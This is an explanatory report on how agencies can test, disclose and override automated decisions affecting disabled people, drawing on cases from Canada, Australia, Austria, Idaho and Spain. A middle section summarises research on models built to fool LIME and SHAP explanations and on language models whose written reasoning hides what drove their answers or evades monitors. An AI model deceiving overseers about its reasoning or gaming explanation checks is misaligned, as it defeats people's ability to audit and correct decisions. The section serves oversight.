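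The most demanding provision bars organisations from subjecting disabled people to AI-assisted decisions without their informed consent, their understanding and access to an equivalent alternative. A disabled person can ask for a human who knows the needs of disabled people either to make the decision or to supervise the AI and make the final decision. The alternative must be similar in availability, timeliness, cost and convenience, so waiting nine months for a human decision would not be equivalent to getting a computer's within a day. Organisations that replace human decisions with AI must also keep people with the expertise to make those decisions. Their staff must be able to recognise when someone is so unlike the people in the data that the system should not assess that person.

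Organisations must acknowledge complaints, give a timeline for dealing with them and let people contest decisions anonymously. They must also keep a public register of harms and contested decisions. Such a register might have helped people with cerebral palsy in Arkansas, who had no way of knowing that others had the same problem. If a system deteriorates until it no longer meets the accessibility or equity criteria, organisations must stop using it until they have fixed the fault.

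The standard uses the word "shall", but compliance is voluntary for now. Accessibility Standards Canada can recommend its standards to the responsible minister, and a law or a contract could make this one binding. Its scope is wide enough to make it a useful model, because it is meant to address automated decision tools older than today's language models and probably covers a points table like Joan Pike's.

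### Four errors among forty people

Reporting results by group creates a statistical problem of its own. Suppose an agency tests its system on 40 people with a psychosocial disability, meaning one that arises from a mental health condition, and finds 4 errors. The numbers are again made up. The observed error rate is 10%, but another 40 people might have produced 2 errors or 7. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, and the Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples:

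(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the observed error rate, 0.10, n is the number of people tested, 40, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The centre is 13.5% and the margin is 9.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 4% to 23%. The system might fail as few as one person in 25 or as many as almost one in four. With 400 errors among 4,000 people, the observed rate would be the same, but the interval would run only from 9.1% to 11.0%.

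An agency can easily misuse a wide interval. If the error rate for everyone else is 5%, and the interval for people with psychosocial disabilities includes 5%, the agency could report no statistically significant difference. That would be true but almost worthless, because the interval also includes 20%. A perfect score can also mislead, because no errors among 10 people is compatible with a true error rate of up to 28%.

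The agency would need nearly 400 people to bring the margin down to about 3 points either side of 10%. For many groups it will never find that many, but it can still ask people who know the disability to read all 40 files. If the four errors all concern people whom an assessor met on a good day, the fault is obvious without statistics. The interval is also valid only for a random sample. If all 40 people came through one well-organised charity, those with the least support are probably missing and the real uncertainty is greater.

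### When most of the flags are wrong

A detection system that screens large numbers of people has a different problem. In a fictional example, a school system screens 10,000 children, 300 of whom have a condition. Its detector has 90% *sensitivity*, meaning it flags 90% of the children who have the condition, and 90% *specificity*, meaning it leaves 90% of the other children unflagged.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
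|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 970 | 1,240 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 8,730 | 8,760 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only 270 of the 1,240 flags, or about 22%, are correct. This share is the *positive predictive value*. The *negative predictive value*, the share of unflagged children who do not have the condition, is 99.7%. Most flags are wrong because children without the condition greatly outnumber those with it, so even a small error rate among children without it produces many false flags.

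In a specialist clinic where 29% of the children have the condition, 79% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A vendor's predictive value from a clinic is therefore a poor guide to how many flags will be correct in a school. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide. The detector classifies 90% of the 10,000 children correctly, while a program that never flagged anybody would classify 97% correctly and miss every child with the condition.

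The 30 missed children need a closer look too. The sensitivity is 90% whether they are a random tenth of the children with the condition or are all deaf children whose way of communicating was missing from the detector's training data.

### Canvas Dx and the option of giving no result

Canvas Dx is a US prescription aid for diagnosing autism in children aged 18 to 72 months when there is concern about developmental delay. A parent answers a questionnaire and uploads two short home videos, which an analyst rates, and a clinician fills in another questionnaire. The algorithm combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It returns a positive or negative result only when it has enough information for a highly accurate prediction, according to *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*. Otherwise it returns "indeterminate".

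In the main trial, which Megerian and colleagues published in 2022, specialists diagnosed the same children without seeing the device's results. The review *Digital Mental Health* reports that 29% of the 425 children were autistic. The device's positive predictive value was 80.8% and its negative predictive value was 98.3%, but only about 32% of the children received a result.

*Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* cites the device's best-known figure, a sensitivity of 98%, which applies only to the children who got a result. About 135 did, and the percentages imply that the device correctly identified roughly 63 autistic children among them. The whole trial included about 123 autistic children, so the device found around half. It gave no answer for nearly all the others and wrongly ruled out autism in very few.

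Later data from 254 real cases look better. The device gave a result in 63.0% of them, with a positive predictive value of 92.4% and a negative predictive value of 97.6%. This is partly because a 2023 change to its thresholds let it give more results, reportedly without altering its accuracy. The positive predictive value may also be higher because doctors prescribed the device for children who were more likely to be autistic, which would raise the figure even if the device were no more accurate.

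Abstention is usually better than a guess, but at the real-world rate it leaves 37 of every 100 children without a result. They still need a full assessment, often after a long wait for a specialist. Where therapy depends on a diagnosis, the wait amounts to a temporary refusal. *Digital Mental Health* notes that indeterminate results are especially common when a child has a complex presentation or other conditions, so the children with the most unusual needs are likely to wait longest. An agency should ask for the abstention rate and the waiting time for each group, because a vendor can make almost any system look accurate by letting it abstain on the hard cases.

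Canvas Dx also sorts indeterminate results into low, moderate and high likelihood of autism, according to *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*. A clinic could use these bands to order its waiting list, although an autistic child in the low band might then wait even longer. Children who get a positive result may be diagnosed much sooner. Their median age at diagnosis is more than a year below the US figure, though part of that gap must come from the device's age limit of six.

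A definite result also needs a safeguard, since about one in five positives in the trial was wrong. US special-education law has a simple one. Regulations under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act forbid a school district to use any single measure or assessment as the sole criterion for deciding whether a child has a disability or what educational programme is appropriate. Canvas Dx produces one combined result, and regulators authorised it as an aid to a clinician's diagnosis, which weakens any argument that its several inputs make it several measures. The rule applies to negative results too, so a district could not turn a child away merely because software found no autism. It does not bind health insurers or home-care programmes, though a drafter could easily extend it to them.

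### Inferring a disability without asking

The parents who upload videos to Canvas Dx know what the software is designed to detect. Other systems can estimate disability from data that people produce for different reasons. Parkinson's disease, for example, affects hand control, and researchers have looked for signs of it in keystroke timing and in cursor movements during web searches. Software can also check photographs for signs of a condition. A bank, employer or insurer with access to such data could in principle run a detection system on people who had not asked to be tested.

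These systems are harder to test. To measure errors, a developer needs to know who has the condition, which usually means recruiting volunteers with a diagnosis. Those volunteers may differ greatly from the people the system later observes. Someone may type slowly because she has Parkinson's, or because she has arthritis, types with one finger or uses a switch instead of a keyboard. Most conditions are also rare in the general population, so even a fairly accurate system may be wrong about most of the people it flags.

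Even a perfect detector would raise the question of consent. A correct flag can reveal a diagnosis that a person has chosen to keep private, or one that no doctor has yet given her. Under CAN-ASC-6.2, consent is meaningful only if she can really refuse and still have an equally effective and timely alternative. A consent box on a benefit application would not meet that condition if refusing consent ended the application. Under the standard, organisations should also refrain from biometric categorisation and emotion analysis of disabled people. Taken literally, that could rule out some tools that disabled people want, but the provision's place under the heading of discriminatory profiling suggests a narrower aim.

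Some software reacts to disability without being designed to detect it. The standard's example is exam software that watches a candidate through a camera and may track eye movements. It could flag a blind student as suspicious, so she must be able to choose a human supervisor without penalty. A rule on covert detection should therefore cover what a system does as well as what its maker says it is for. The simplest rule would require an agency to ask before it looks for a disability, and forbid it to base an adverse decision on one it inferred without asking.

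### The evidence on I-CAN

Australia's new planning process for the NDIS will test how well one assessment can serve people with very different disabilities. The NDIA intends to assess people aged 16 and over, whatever their disability, with an interview based on the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN), version 6. I-CAN covers 12 areas of life, such as mobility and personal care. The NDIA's *Developing a new support needs assessment* describes it as the "gold standard" of available, validated tools.

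The published evidence for the I-CAN, a tool for assessing support needs, is narrow. The tool was originally for people with developmental disability, and trials in mental health and rehabilitation came later (Arnold, Riches and colleagues, 2009, *The I-CAN*). *I-CAN* (2014) examined version 4.2. Among 186 people, the items within its scales were fairly consistent with one another (0.73 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect). In a group of 49, its classification of support needs agreed almost completely with expert judgment (a kappa of 0.94, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect). This is a good result for the people in the study, but a group of 49 is far too small to break down by disability.

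The developers' list of studies, the Centre for Disability Studies' *I-CAN Published articles and chapters* (2025), ends in 2016. The Centre's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) answers a question about newer research with a link to that list.

In The Guardian's *NDIS tool to determine support not tested on variety of disability types*, several experts object to a general launch of I-CAN on this evidence. Marjorie Collins, president of the Institute of Clinical Psychologists, accepts that the tool is reliable for people with intellectual disability, but knows of no publications on whether it is valid for people with brain injury, autism or psychosocial disability. Kelly Gough, president of the Australian Psychological Society, notes that health professionals conducted the studies' interviews, while the NDIA would not require its assessors to have that background. The Australian Autism Alliance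 (2026) welcomes a single tool in principle but has not endorsed this one for autistic people. The research centre ADM+S warns that a tool based on self-reporting may miss the needs of autistic people who mask, or hide their difficulties to get by socially.

The NDIA replies that I-CAN is appropriate for all disability types and that researchers have tested it extensively in real settings. According to the NDIA's *Assessments and Budgeting co-design working group meeting December 2025*, the first 80 assessors will be health professionals or have a relevant qualification, which partly answers Gough. The developers reply that the NDIS will use a customised version of I-CAN v6 with an extra questionnaire and extra modules, and that the Centre for Disability Studies and the University of Melbourne will help the agency test and refine it over five years.

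That reply is fair, but it weakens the claim that the tool is already validated. If the NDIS version is new, studies of version 4.2 cannot show that it works, and neither could a perfect study of version 6. The research programme might show it, but much of the work would come after launch, when mistakes already affect people's support. The researchers who monitor the results would also belong to the partnership developing the tool. *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (Weisenberger, 2026), a submission to the Senate, makes the broader complaint that nobody has properly validated or independently reviewed I-CAN.

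I-CAN may still work well for people with brain injuries or psychosocial disabilities, and human planners have no published error rate for those groups either. But the agency could run the test the critics want before the April 2027 launch, and it has not given a good reason not to.

### A test plan for use before launch

The plan proposed below draws on the Canadian standard and on the failures described so far. It suits a system that decides access to services, and most of it would also work for one that detects disability.

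| Step | What the agency does | A fault this could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the groups | Pays a panel of disabled people to list the conditions, combinations and situations to test | The software mishandles a condition that its developers overlooked |
| Set the limits | Agrees with the panel, before anyone sees results, how many false negatives are tolerable for each grade of harm | Managers move the limit to fit the result |
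| Find the people | Recruits extra people from small groups, including people who sign or do not speak | A group is too small to judge |
| Settle the right answer | Asks two people who know the disability, and have not seen the system's result, to decide each case after talking to the person | The system faithfully repeats old, inadequate budgets |
| Repeat the assessment | Assesses some people twice, on good and bad days and with different assessors | Joan Pike scores 8 one day and 11 the next |
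| Run it in parallel | Runs the system for several months without changing anyone's service, and reads every case where it would have made a large cut | The formula fails on a combination that nobody listed |
| Publish the results | Reports errors, abstentions and waiting times for each group, with intervals | A high accuracy figure hides long waits |

The panel should help shape the design before it is finished. A person with an episodic condition will know that applicants tend to describe their best days, and someone who uses a communication device will know how long she needs to answer. Members of the NDIA's working group raised similar points in December 2025, when they asked whether the rating scale could reliably measure fluctuating needs and how independent validation would happen. The NDIA's record of the meeting lists these questions but includes no answers.

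For the most serious decisions, a group should pass only if the upper end of its confidence interval is below the limit. Suppose the limit is 15% false negatives. Four errors among 40 people is a rate of 10%, but the true rate could be 23%, so the group does not pass. Forty errors among 400 people is also 10%, but the upper end is about 13%, so the group passes. Without this condition, the agency would benefit from testing as few people as possible, because a tiny sample can rarely show that a system is harmful.

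The drawback is that the smallest groups may never pass. A human would then have to decide their cases, which takes longer and does not guarantee a better answer. That seems acceptable where an error could injure someone, provided that person keeps their existing service while they wait. For a bus pass that the agency can issue the same day, the observed error rate and a quick correction may be enough. The panel also needs the power to postpone the launch for a group that fails. In December 2025, the members of the Australian working group were still asking the NDIA what they could influence.

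## Choosing a model that staff and outsiders can inspect

A test before launch can show that a system fails deafblind applicants, but whether anyone can then find the cause depends largely on the type of model. A clerk could spot a wrong entry in Joan Pike's points table in a few minutes. With a large neural network, even the people who built it may only be able to guess at the cause.

An agency has four broad options. A points table or decision tree applies fixed rules step by step. A regression starts from a base figure and adds or subtracts a weight, estimated from past records, for each factor. A complex model such as a neural network often comes with a second program to explain its results. A language model, the technology behind chatbots, can read an assessor's notes and write a decision and an explanation for it.

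| Model | What an outsider can check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Points table or decision tree | Every step, by hand | A tidy layout makes arbitrary points and cut-offs look considered |
| Regression | The weight of each factor, and the total | A weight looks like a fact about people's needs but may only reflect past spending |
| Complex model with an added explanation | Inputs, results and error rates | The explanation comes from a separate calculation, which may not match the model's |
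| Language model that writes its reasons | Whether the facts it cites are in the file, and whether irrelevant changes alter the result | Convincing reasons may have had no part in producing the result |

Because anyone can read the weights in a regression, it is easy to miss that they can reproduce past underfunding. Suppose an agency has never paid for sign language interpreters. Its records will show little spending on deaf people, so a regression on those records will give deafness a low weight. Only someone who knows that history will see what is wrong with the weight.

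Added explanations can also be manipulated. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, change a person's details slightly, measure how the model's result changes and estimate how much each detail contributed. Many of the altered records describe people who could not exist, such as someone who cannot leave her bed but walks to the shops. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes models built to exploit this. They discriminated by race on real records but not on the artificial ones, and the explanations often pointed to harmless factors instead of race. A vendor would have to cheat deliberately to do the same, but an agency that relied on the explanation alone would have little chance of noticing.

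### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that nobody should rely on explanations added to a complex model when the stakes are high. She reasons that an explanation that matched the model in every case would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model for 90% of people, it gives the other 10% a false account, and they have no way of knowing it.

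She also finds that, contrary to common belief, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when each item in the data has a clear meaning, such as age or the ability to dress. In her best-known example, a short list of rules using age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest in Florida records about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose workings are secret.

Research on job services partly supports Rudin's claim. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, describe a German comparison in which different methods of predicting long-term unemployment were about equally accurate but had very different effects on fairness. They also describe a more complex Flemish tool that was more accurate overall than a simple rule, but its false alarms fell more unevenly on groups such as disabled and older people. Rudin's claim therefore does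 not hold in every case, but an agency that looked only at accuracy would have missed the uneven false alarms.

Rudin proposes that nobody should use a complex model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a complex model to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The milder version is probably the better contract term, because without it the agency would have to prove that such a model exists, though the vendor is in a much better position to try building one.

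### Scans and long medical records

The best reply to Rudin is that some inputs are not lists of meaningful items. The scan that first suggested Joan Pike's multiple sclerosis consists of a huge number of pixels. No pixel means anything alone, so nobody could write a useful points table for them. A thousand pages of medical notes pose a similar problem.

Rudin argues that researchers can build interpretability into image models too. Her group has designed networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of known examples and show the matches, as a birdwatcher might compare a wing or a beak. This is better than a heat map that highlights the areas of a picture that influenced a network's output. In one of her examples, the heat maps for a photograph of a husky were almost the same for the labels "husky" and "flute". But a doctor may see that two patches of a scan look alike and still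 not know why the resemblance matters.

A sensible compromise is to allow a complex model to read the evidence but use a simple one to decide what a person gets. A neurologist can check a flagged scan against an examination and other tests, so the diagnosis does not depend on anyone understanding the complex model. A points table can then use the confirmed diagnosis. This works less well when software summarizes medical records. A nurse can check a statement in the summary if the software gives the page it came from, but she will not notice that the summary left out a letter about the patient's bad days unless she reads the whole file.

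### Reasons written by a language model

A language model will explain any decision in plain English, but the reasons it writes may not be the ones that produced the decision.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models describe their reasoning faithfully in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, a faithful account would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The unfaithful accounts were typically longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed letter may still be inaccurate. In Joan Pike's case, an assessor's stray comment that she "seems to cope" might lead to a cut in her hours while the letter discussed only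 washing and dressing.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found a related fault without using artificial hints. The researchers asked models whether one thing was greater than another, then reversed the question. Sometimes a model answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and argued plausibly for each answer. GPT-4o-mini did this for 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it for 0.04% when it reasoned at length. These models are now old, and the rates vary so much between models that an agency would have to test the one it uses.

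However, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that models are much less able to hide their reasoning when a task is too difficult to do without writing out the steps. This is reassuring for hard, multi-step problems but less so for care decisions, because a model can probably produce "14 hours" from the file as a whole and write the reasons afterwards.

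Some lawyers ask for less than Rudin does. In *What's in the Box?*, Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019) argue that computer-aided decisions should meet the standard that already applies to officials, who must give reasons that refer to the law and the relevant facts. They see no more need for mathematical transparency than for a scan of an official's brain. They propose an "administrative Turing test", which a system passes if a caseworker cannot immediately tell its decisions from human ones.

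They are right that an official's stated reasons can also be false. But their test is now much too easy to pass, because language models are good at writing like officials. A lawyer can also question an official about a decision, and one official's private prejudice does not affect every applicant in the state. If an agency uses a language model at all, it is safer to use it to find relevant passages for a human to check, and to set the hours with a fixed table. The agency can also change a detail that should not matter, such as the applicant's name, and see whether the result changes.

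### A readable formula in Austria

In 2018, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began piloting a system that estimated each job seeker's chance of finding work. The system took health impairment into account, though it was not a disability service. Its developers published one of its equations.

Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, give the version for newly unemployed people with complete records. It estimates the chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months. The sum starts at 0.10 and adds a number, or coefficient, for each fact that applies. A standard formula turns the total, t, into a probability:

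p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Lukas, a fictional 26-year-old Austrian, has finished an apprenticeship (+0.28) and works in a service job. He has worked steadily apart from one short spell of unemployment (+0.65), and he lives in a district with a weaker job market (−0.34). His total is 0.69, which gives a chance of 66.6%. If the AMS records a health impairment, the equation subtracts 0.67, which lowers his total to 0.02 and his chance to 50.5%.

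The coefficient changes the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Subtracting 0.67 multiplies the odds by e⁻⁰·⁶⁷, or about 0.51, so Lukas's odds fall from 2:1 to roughly even. The multiplier is the same for everyone, but the change in percentage points depends on where a person starts. Someone who started at 90% would fall only to about 82%.

The impairment lowers Lukas's score enough to move him from the high group to the middle group, which would probably get him more help. The high group was for people with more than a 66% chance on this measure, and the AMS planned to give them little support. The low group was for people with less than a 25% chance of working 180 days in two years. Everyone else went into the middle group, the main target for support.

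Near the bottom of the scale, it could have the opposite effect. The published equation does not cover the two-year prediction, but if impairment had the same coefficient there, a woman with a 35% chance would fall to 22%, which would put her in the low group. Accounts differ on what she would lose. Achterhold and colleagues say this group goes to outside providers without AMS support measures. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the group kept access to 90–95% of measures but not to expensive specialised training.

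Even on the milder account, this is hard to call fair. If employers avoid hiring people with impairments, the records will reflect that, and the coefficient may describe the employers' behaviour quite accurately. The service would then refuse her costly training partly because employers had treated people like her badly. The equation predicts who will find work, which is different from predicting who will benefit from training. This weakens the defence the AMS could offer, that it is spending money where it does most good.

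Publication let outsiders see other doubtful choices. The model records impairment as yes or no, so a bad knee counts the same as severe epilepsy, and the same for a roofer as for a translator. It counts care duties only for women, and also gives women a coefficient of −0.14 for being women. Critics understandably objected to both.

Yet the coefficients could not show who would lose support. Achterhold and colleagues reconstructed the variant for young adults and applied it to data on 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna. It misclassified about a third of them. It was also more likely to wrongly put women in the high group, where they would miss out on support, a harm that a reader would not expect from a negative coefficient. The researchers did not test for bias by disability. An agency needs to run that test as well as publish its formula.

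The court case concerned data protection law and did not decide whether the −0.67 was fair. In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the system from January 2021, but a federal court lifted the ban in December 2020. The country's highest administrative court annulled that judgment in Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) and sent the case back. On 1 September 2025 the federal court again ruled for the AMS. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court held that the system was not prohibited automated decision-making, because advisers kept full authority to depart from the score. Eurofound describes the decision as supporting continued use of the tool, but VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had already had to delete the data and that the project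 is over.

### A simple formula kept secret in Idaho

The Idaho budget tool behind Joan Pike's story was also easy to understand, but the state would not let anyone see it. According to Midpage, Idaho changed the tool's weights, variables and base figure in July 2011, and many adults with developmental disabilities received letters that cut their budgets without giving a reason. The ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint*, filed on their behalf, put the largest cuts at 42%. The state health department called its method a trade secret. A lawyer for the plaintiffs told Courthouse News that until the lawsuit, officials "literally refused to show the formula to anyone".

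The secret budget formula in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* was a long sum. Judge B. Lynn Winmill's 2016 ruling in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho describes how an assessor filled in a six-page form by hand and copied the answers into a computer. The program started with a fixed amount and adjusted it for each answer. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which makes $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments. Anyone with the list of amounts and a calculator could have checked her budget.

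Early in the case, the court stopped the cuts and ordered the department to let the plaintiffs copy the documents behind their budgets. Among these documents, the *Preliminary Injunction* lists four versions of the tool dated from November 2007 to July 2009, the last two four days apart. Anyone checking a budget therefore needed the version in use when it was set.

The worst faults were in the data, and much of the evidence came from the department's own research analyst when lawyers questioned him. Idaho started with 3,512 people's records from 2009 and 2010 and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and one of the remaining records listed a $24 million budget for one person. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733, about a fifth of the original set. The ruling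 gives the unused share as 66%, which seems to leave out the first 1,300. One region was also substantially under-represented because its record-keeping had changed.

The department replied that 733 records were enough for statistically significant results. Judge Winmill was not persuaded, because the many known errors suggested that there were others and that quality control was poor. The sample size would have answered the objection only if the usable records resembled the lost ones, and the missing region was a reason to doubt that they did. The department also argued that the average person spent less than their budget. Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics". By the department's own estimates, the tool gave too little to as many as 10% or 15% of people, which would be several hundred.

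Nobody had checked how many budgets were too small, and the department had not recalculated the tool each year, though it knew it should. Before the state abolished a human review of the budgets, reviewers had raised 62% of those they reconsidered. People with strong cases were probably more likely to ask for a review, so 62% is not the tool's overall error rate, but it is high enough that the department should have investigated.

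In March 2016 Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. He gave the department 90 days to produce plans to improve the tool and test it regularly, and to repair the appeals process. He rejected the claim that the budget limits discriminated on their face, and he left the design of a better tool to the two sides and their experts. A separate partial settlement, which he provisionally approved, gave participants and the public the right to inspect and copy the budget methods.

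Disclosure gave people the evidence to win, but it could not make the state build a replacement for the tool quickly. The ACLU of Idaho's page on the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, records that in 2024, eight years after the ruling, the court appointed a special master, an outside official who helps carry out its orders, to speed up the replacement.

### BOSCO and the right to source code

The plaintiffs in Idaho needed the formula, while a case in Spain concerned *source code*, the instructions that programmers write. The code was for BOSCO, a government program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. The program matters to disabled people because the income limit for the discount is higher for a household that includes someone with an officially recognised disability of at least 33%.

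The eligibility rules were already public, but Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, found signs that BOSCO was rejecting people who qualified under them. Civio asked for the code in 2018. Spain's transparency council granted access to technical specifications and test results, but not the code. Two courts then sided with the government, which argued that releasing the code would infringe intellectual property and endanger security.

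On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court overruled the lower courts and ordered the government to give Civio access to the code. It held that intellectual property did not automatically outweigh the public's right to information, especially when a program affects people's social rights. It also did not accept that openness necessarily makes software less safe, since outside scrutiny can help find weaknesses.

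Civio's case is strong because a program can depart from the rules it is meant to apply, as happened with the coding errors in Arkansas. Reading the code can reveal what the computer will do, provided it is the version in use, whereas a published rulebook describes what officials intended. Source code is less informative for a neural network, whose behaviour depends mostly on numerical weights learned from data, so a law that mentions only code would leave out the most important part of such systems.

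### Gaming, trade secrets and cost

Agencies often fear that people who know the formula will tailor their answers to it. In Idaho, the publisher of a questionnaire called the Scales of Independent Behavior–Revised raised the same concern about "teaching to the test". People could look at the questions used to score them but not make copies, and hearing officers refused to let them use the booklet at appeals. Yet an assessor had to copy and add up scores from many pages by hand, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

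People who know the formula may game answers that nobody checks, but the risk is much smaller for age, living situation or a need that a doctor has documented. Knowing the formula can also make answers more accurate. If Joan Pike had known that the score depended on how much help she needed with dressing, she might have told the assessor about her bad days. Secrecy also tends to favour people whose advisers have seen enough cases to work out what counts. Checking the inputs is a better defence against gaming than hiding the formula. Systems that look for fraud may need to keep some details secret, but an independent expert can still examine the method in confidence.

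The publisher also claimed copyright and feared financial loss. Winmill accepted that its interest was legitimate but held that people's need to correct errors outweighed it. He suggested disclosing only the pages a person needed, under an order limiting their further use. National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that a later settlement let every participant copy the scoring book. An agency can avoid most such disputes, including one like Australia's over its aged-care tool, by buying only systems whose contracts allow disclosure.

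Cost is a weak objection to publishing a simple model, since putting a points table on a website costs almost nothing. Preparing years of records for outside experts costs more, partly because removing personal details takes skilled work. But secrecy can be expensive too. In 2016 Judge Winmill ordered Idaho to pay $400,234.26 towards the plaintiffs' legal fees, excluding work on the motions he was deciding.

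### Can an outsider reproduce the result?

Agencies can publish a great deal without explaining how they reached a decision. When a campaigner asked for the source code of Austria's job-service system, the reply from AMS (2019) included a list of the open-source programs its developer used, such as the database PostgreSQL. That list does not show how the system produces its results.

A better test is whether an outside expert can reproduce a person's result from their recorded inputs and the disclosed material, without the agency's help. The expert would need the version of the model in use on the day of the decision, every weight and cut-off, and the rules for rounding and missing answers. The expert should check a random sample of cases and extra ones from small groups, because a fault that affects only deafblind people might not appear in 50 ordinary files.

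Joan Pike's table passes easily. Idaho's 2011 letters fail because they showed only a total. The Austrian equation also fails. Anyone can do Lukas's sum, but Achterhold and colleagues note that the equation is a simplified stand-in for the procedure the AMS used, which the AMS never fully disclosed. A neural network can pass if the agency gives the expert a working copy, although she may still be unable to explain its result. The same is true of a language model, but it may also give different answers to the same file, and its vendor may withdraw the version the agency used. An agency that cannot keep a fixed copy of a language model should not use it to set anyone's hours.

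Reproducing a result shows that the agency applied its formula as described, but the formula may still be bad. An expert could have reproduced every budget in Idaho to the cent without learning about the $24 million record. For systems that can cause serious harm, the expert should also receive the development data, with names removed, and try to rebuild the weights from it. If Idaho had allowed this in 2011, the expert would have asked within days what had happened to the other 2,779 records.

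A drafter could write the basic test this way: "An agency may not rely on a system for an adverse decision unless an independent expert, given the recorded inputs and the disclosed material, can reproduce the result." If the expert gets a different result, the rule should require the agency to continue the person's existing service until it has found out why.

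## Giving staff the power to change a result

Even if an agency publishes its formula and applies it correctly, the result may be wrong for a particular person, and somebody then needs the power to set a different figure. Assessors in one large Australian care programme lack that power, and Australia plans to run its disability scheme in a similar way. The dispute over the two programmes has produced most of the arguments that anyone drafting an override will face.

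### Aged care: assessors who must accept the result

Support at Home pays for care that lets older Australians, many of them disabled, stay at home. An assessor visits or telephones, asks about the person's health, mobility and circumstances, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) page *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm that sorts people into funding levels. A second algorithm gives each person a priority category, which affects how long they wait for the funding. Since 1 November 2025, assessors have had to accept both results.

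Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that early guidance from the health department promised assessors an override, but the tool went live without one. According to Senate inquiry evidence reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, the decision to omit it was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, about 18 months before the launch. Yet an email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) shows that officials were still settling "dot points on override" on 14 October 2025. HelloCare (2026) reports that Lynda Henderson, a consultant on the working group that helped design the tool, called the finished system a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended.

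At the inquiry, Senator David Pocock asked officials what the assessors were for. Part of the answer is that they still control the inputs, so an assessor who typed the wrong answer can correct it, and the result may change. But if every answer is accurate and the result is still wrong, she must either leave the person short of care or record something false, which corrupts the data the department needs to improve the tool. An override would let her change the result without falsifying the answers.

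Liao counts 989 requests for review since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. Those 989 arrived in about seven months, so the yearly rate was roughly ten times the old one. Some of the increase may be due to publicity or to the whole programme being new.

By early June the department had closed 606 of the requests. It upheld 92 decisions and changed 132, while 215 people withdrew and 102 requests had no legal standing. The other 65 are unexplained. Reviewers changed 59% of the decisions they examined. Like Idaho's 62%, that figure covers only people who chose to request a review, so it is not the tool's error rate.

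The priority category has caused some of the worst distress. In SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'*, Lynne Meehan, a former intensive care worker, describes trying to get help for her 91-year-old father, John Wilson, who had had sepsis. He received a low priority and died before any funding arrived. Her account does not establish that earlier care would have kept him alive. The tool also repeatedly underrated the urgency of motor neurone disease, which can take away a person's ability to move, swallow and breathe within a few years. On 3 June 2026 the government gave people with the disease a separate priority pathway, which Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, called a confession rather than a reform.

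### The Ombudsman's report and the government's reply

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how the tool turned answers into results.

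The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients. One was that agencies should publish their rules and algorithms, give plain-language explanations and offer a way to seek review. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions.

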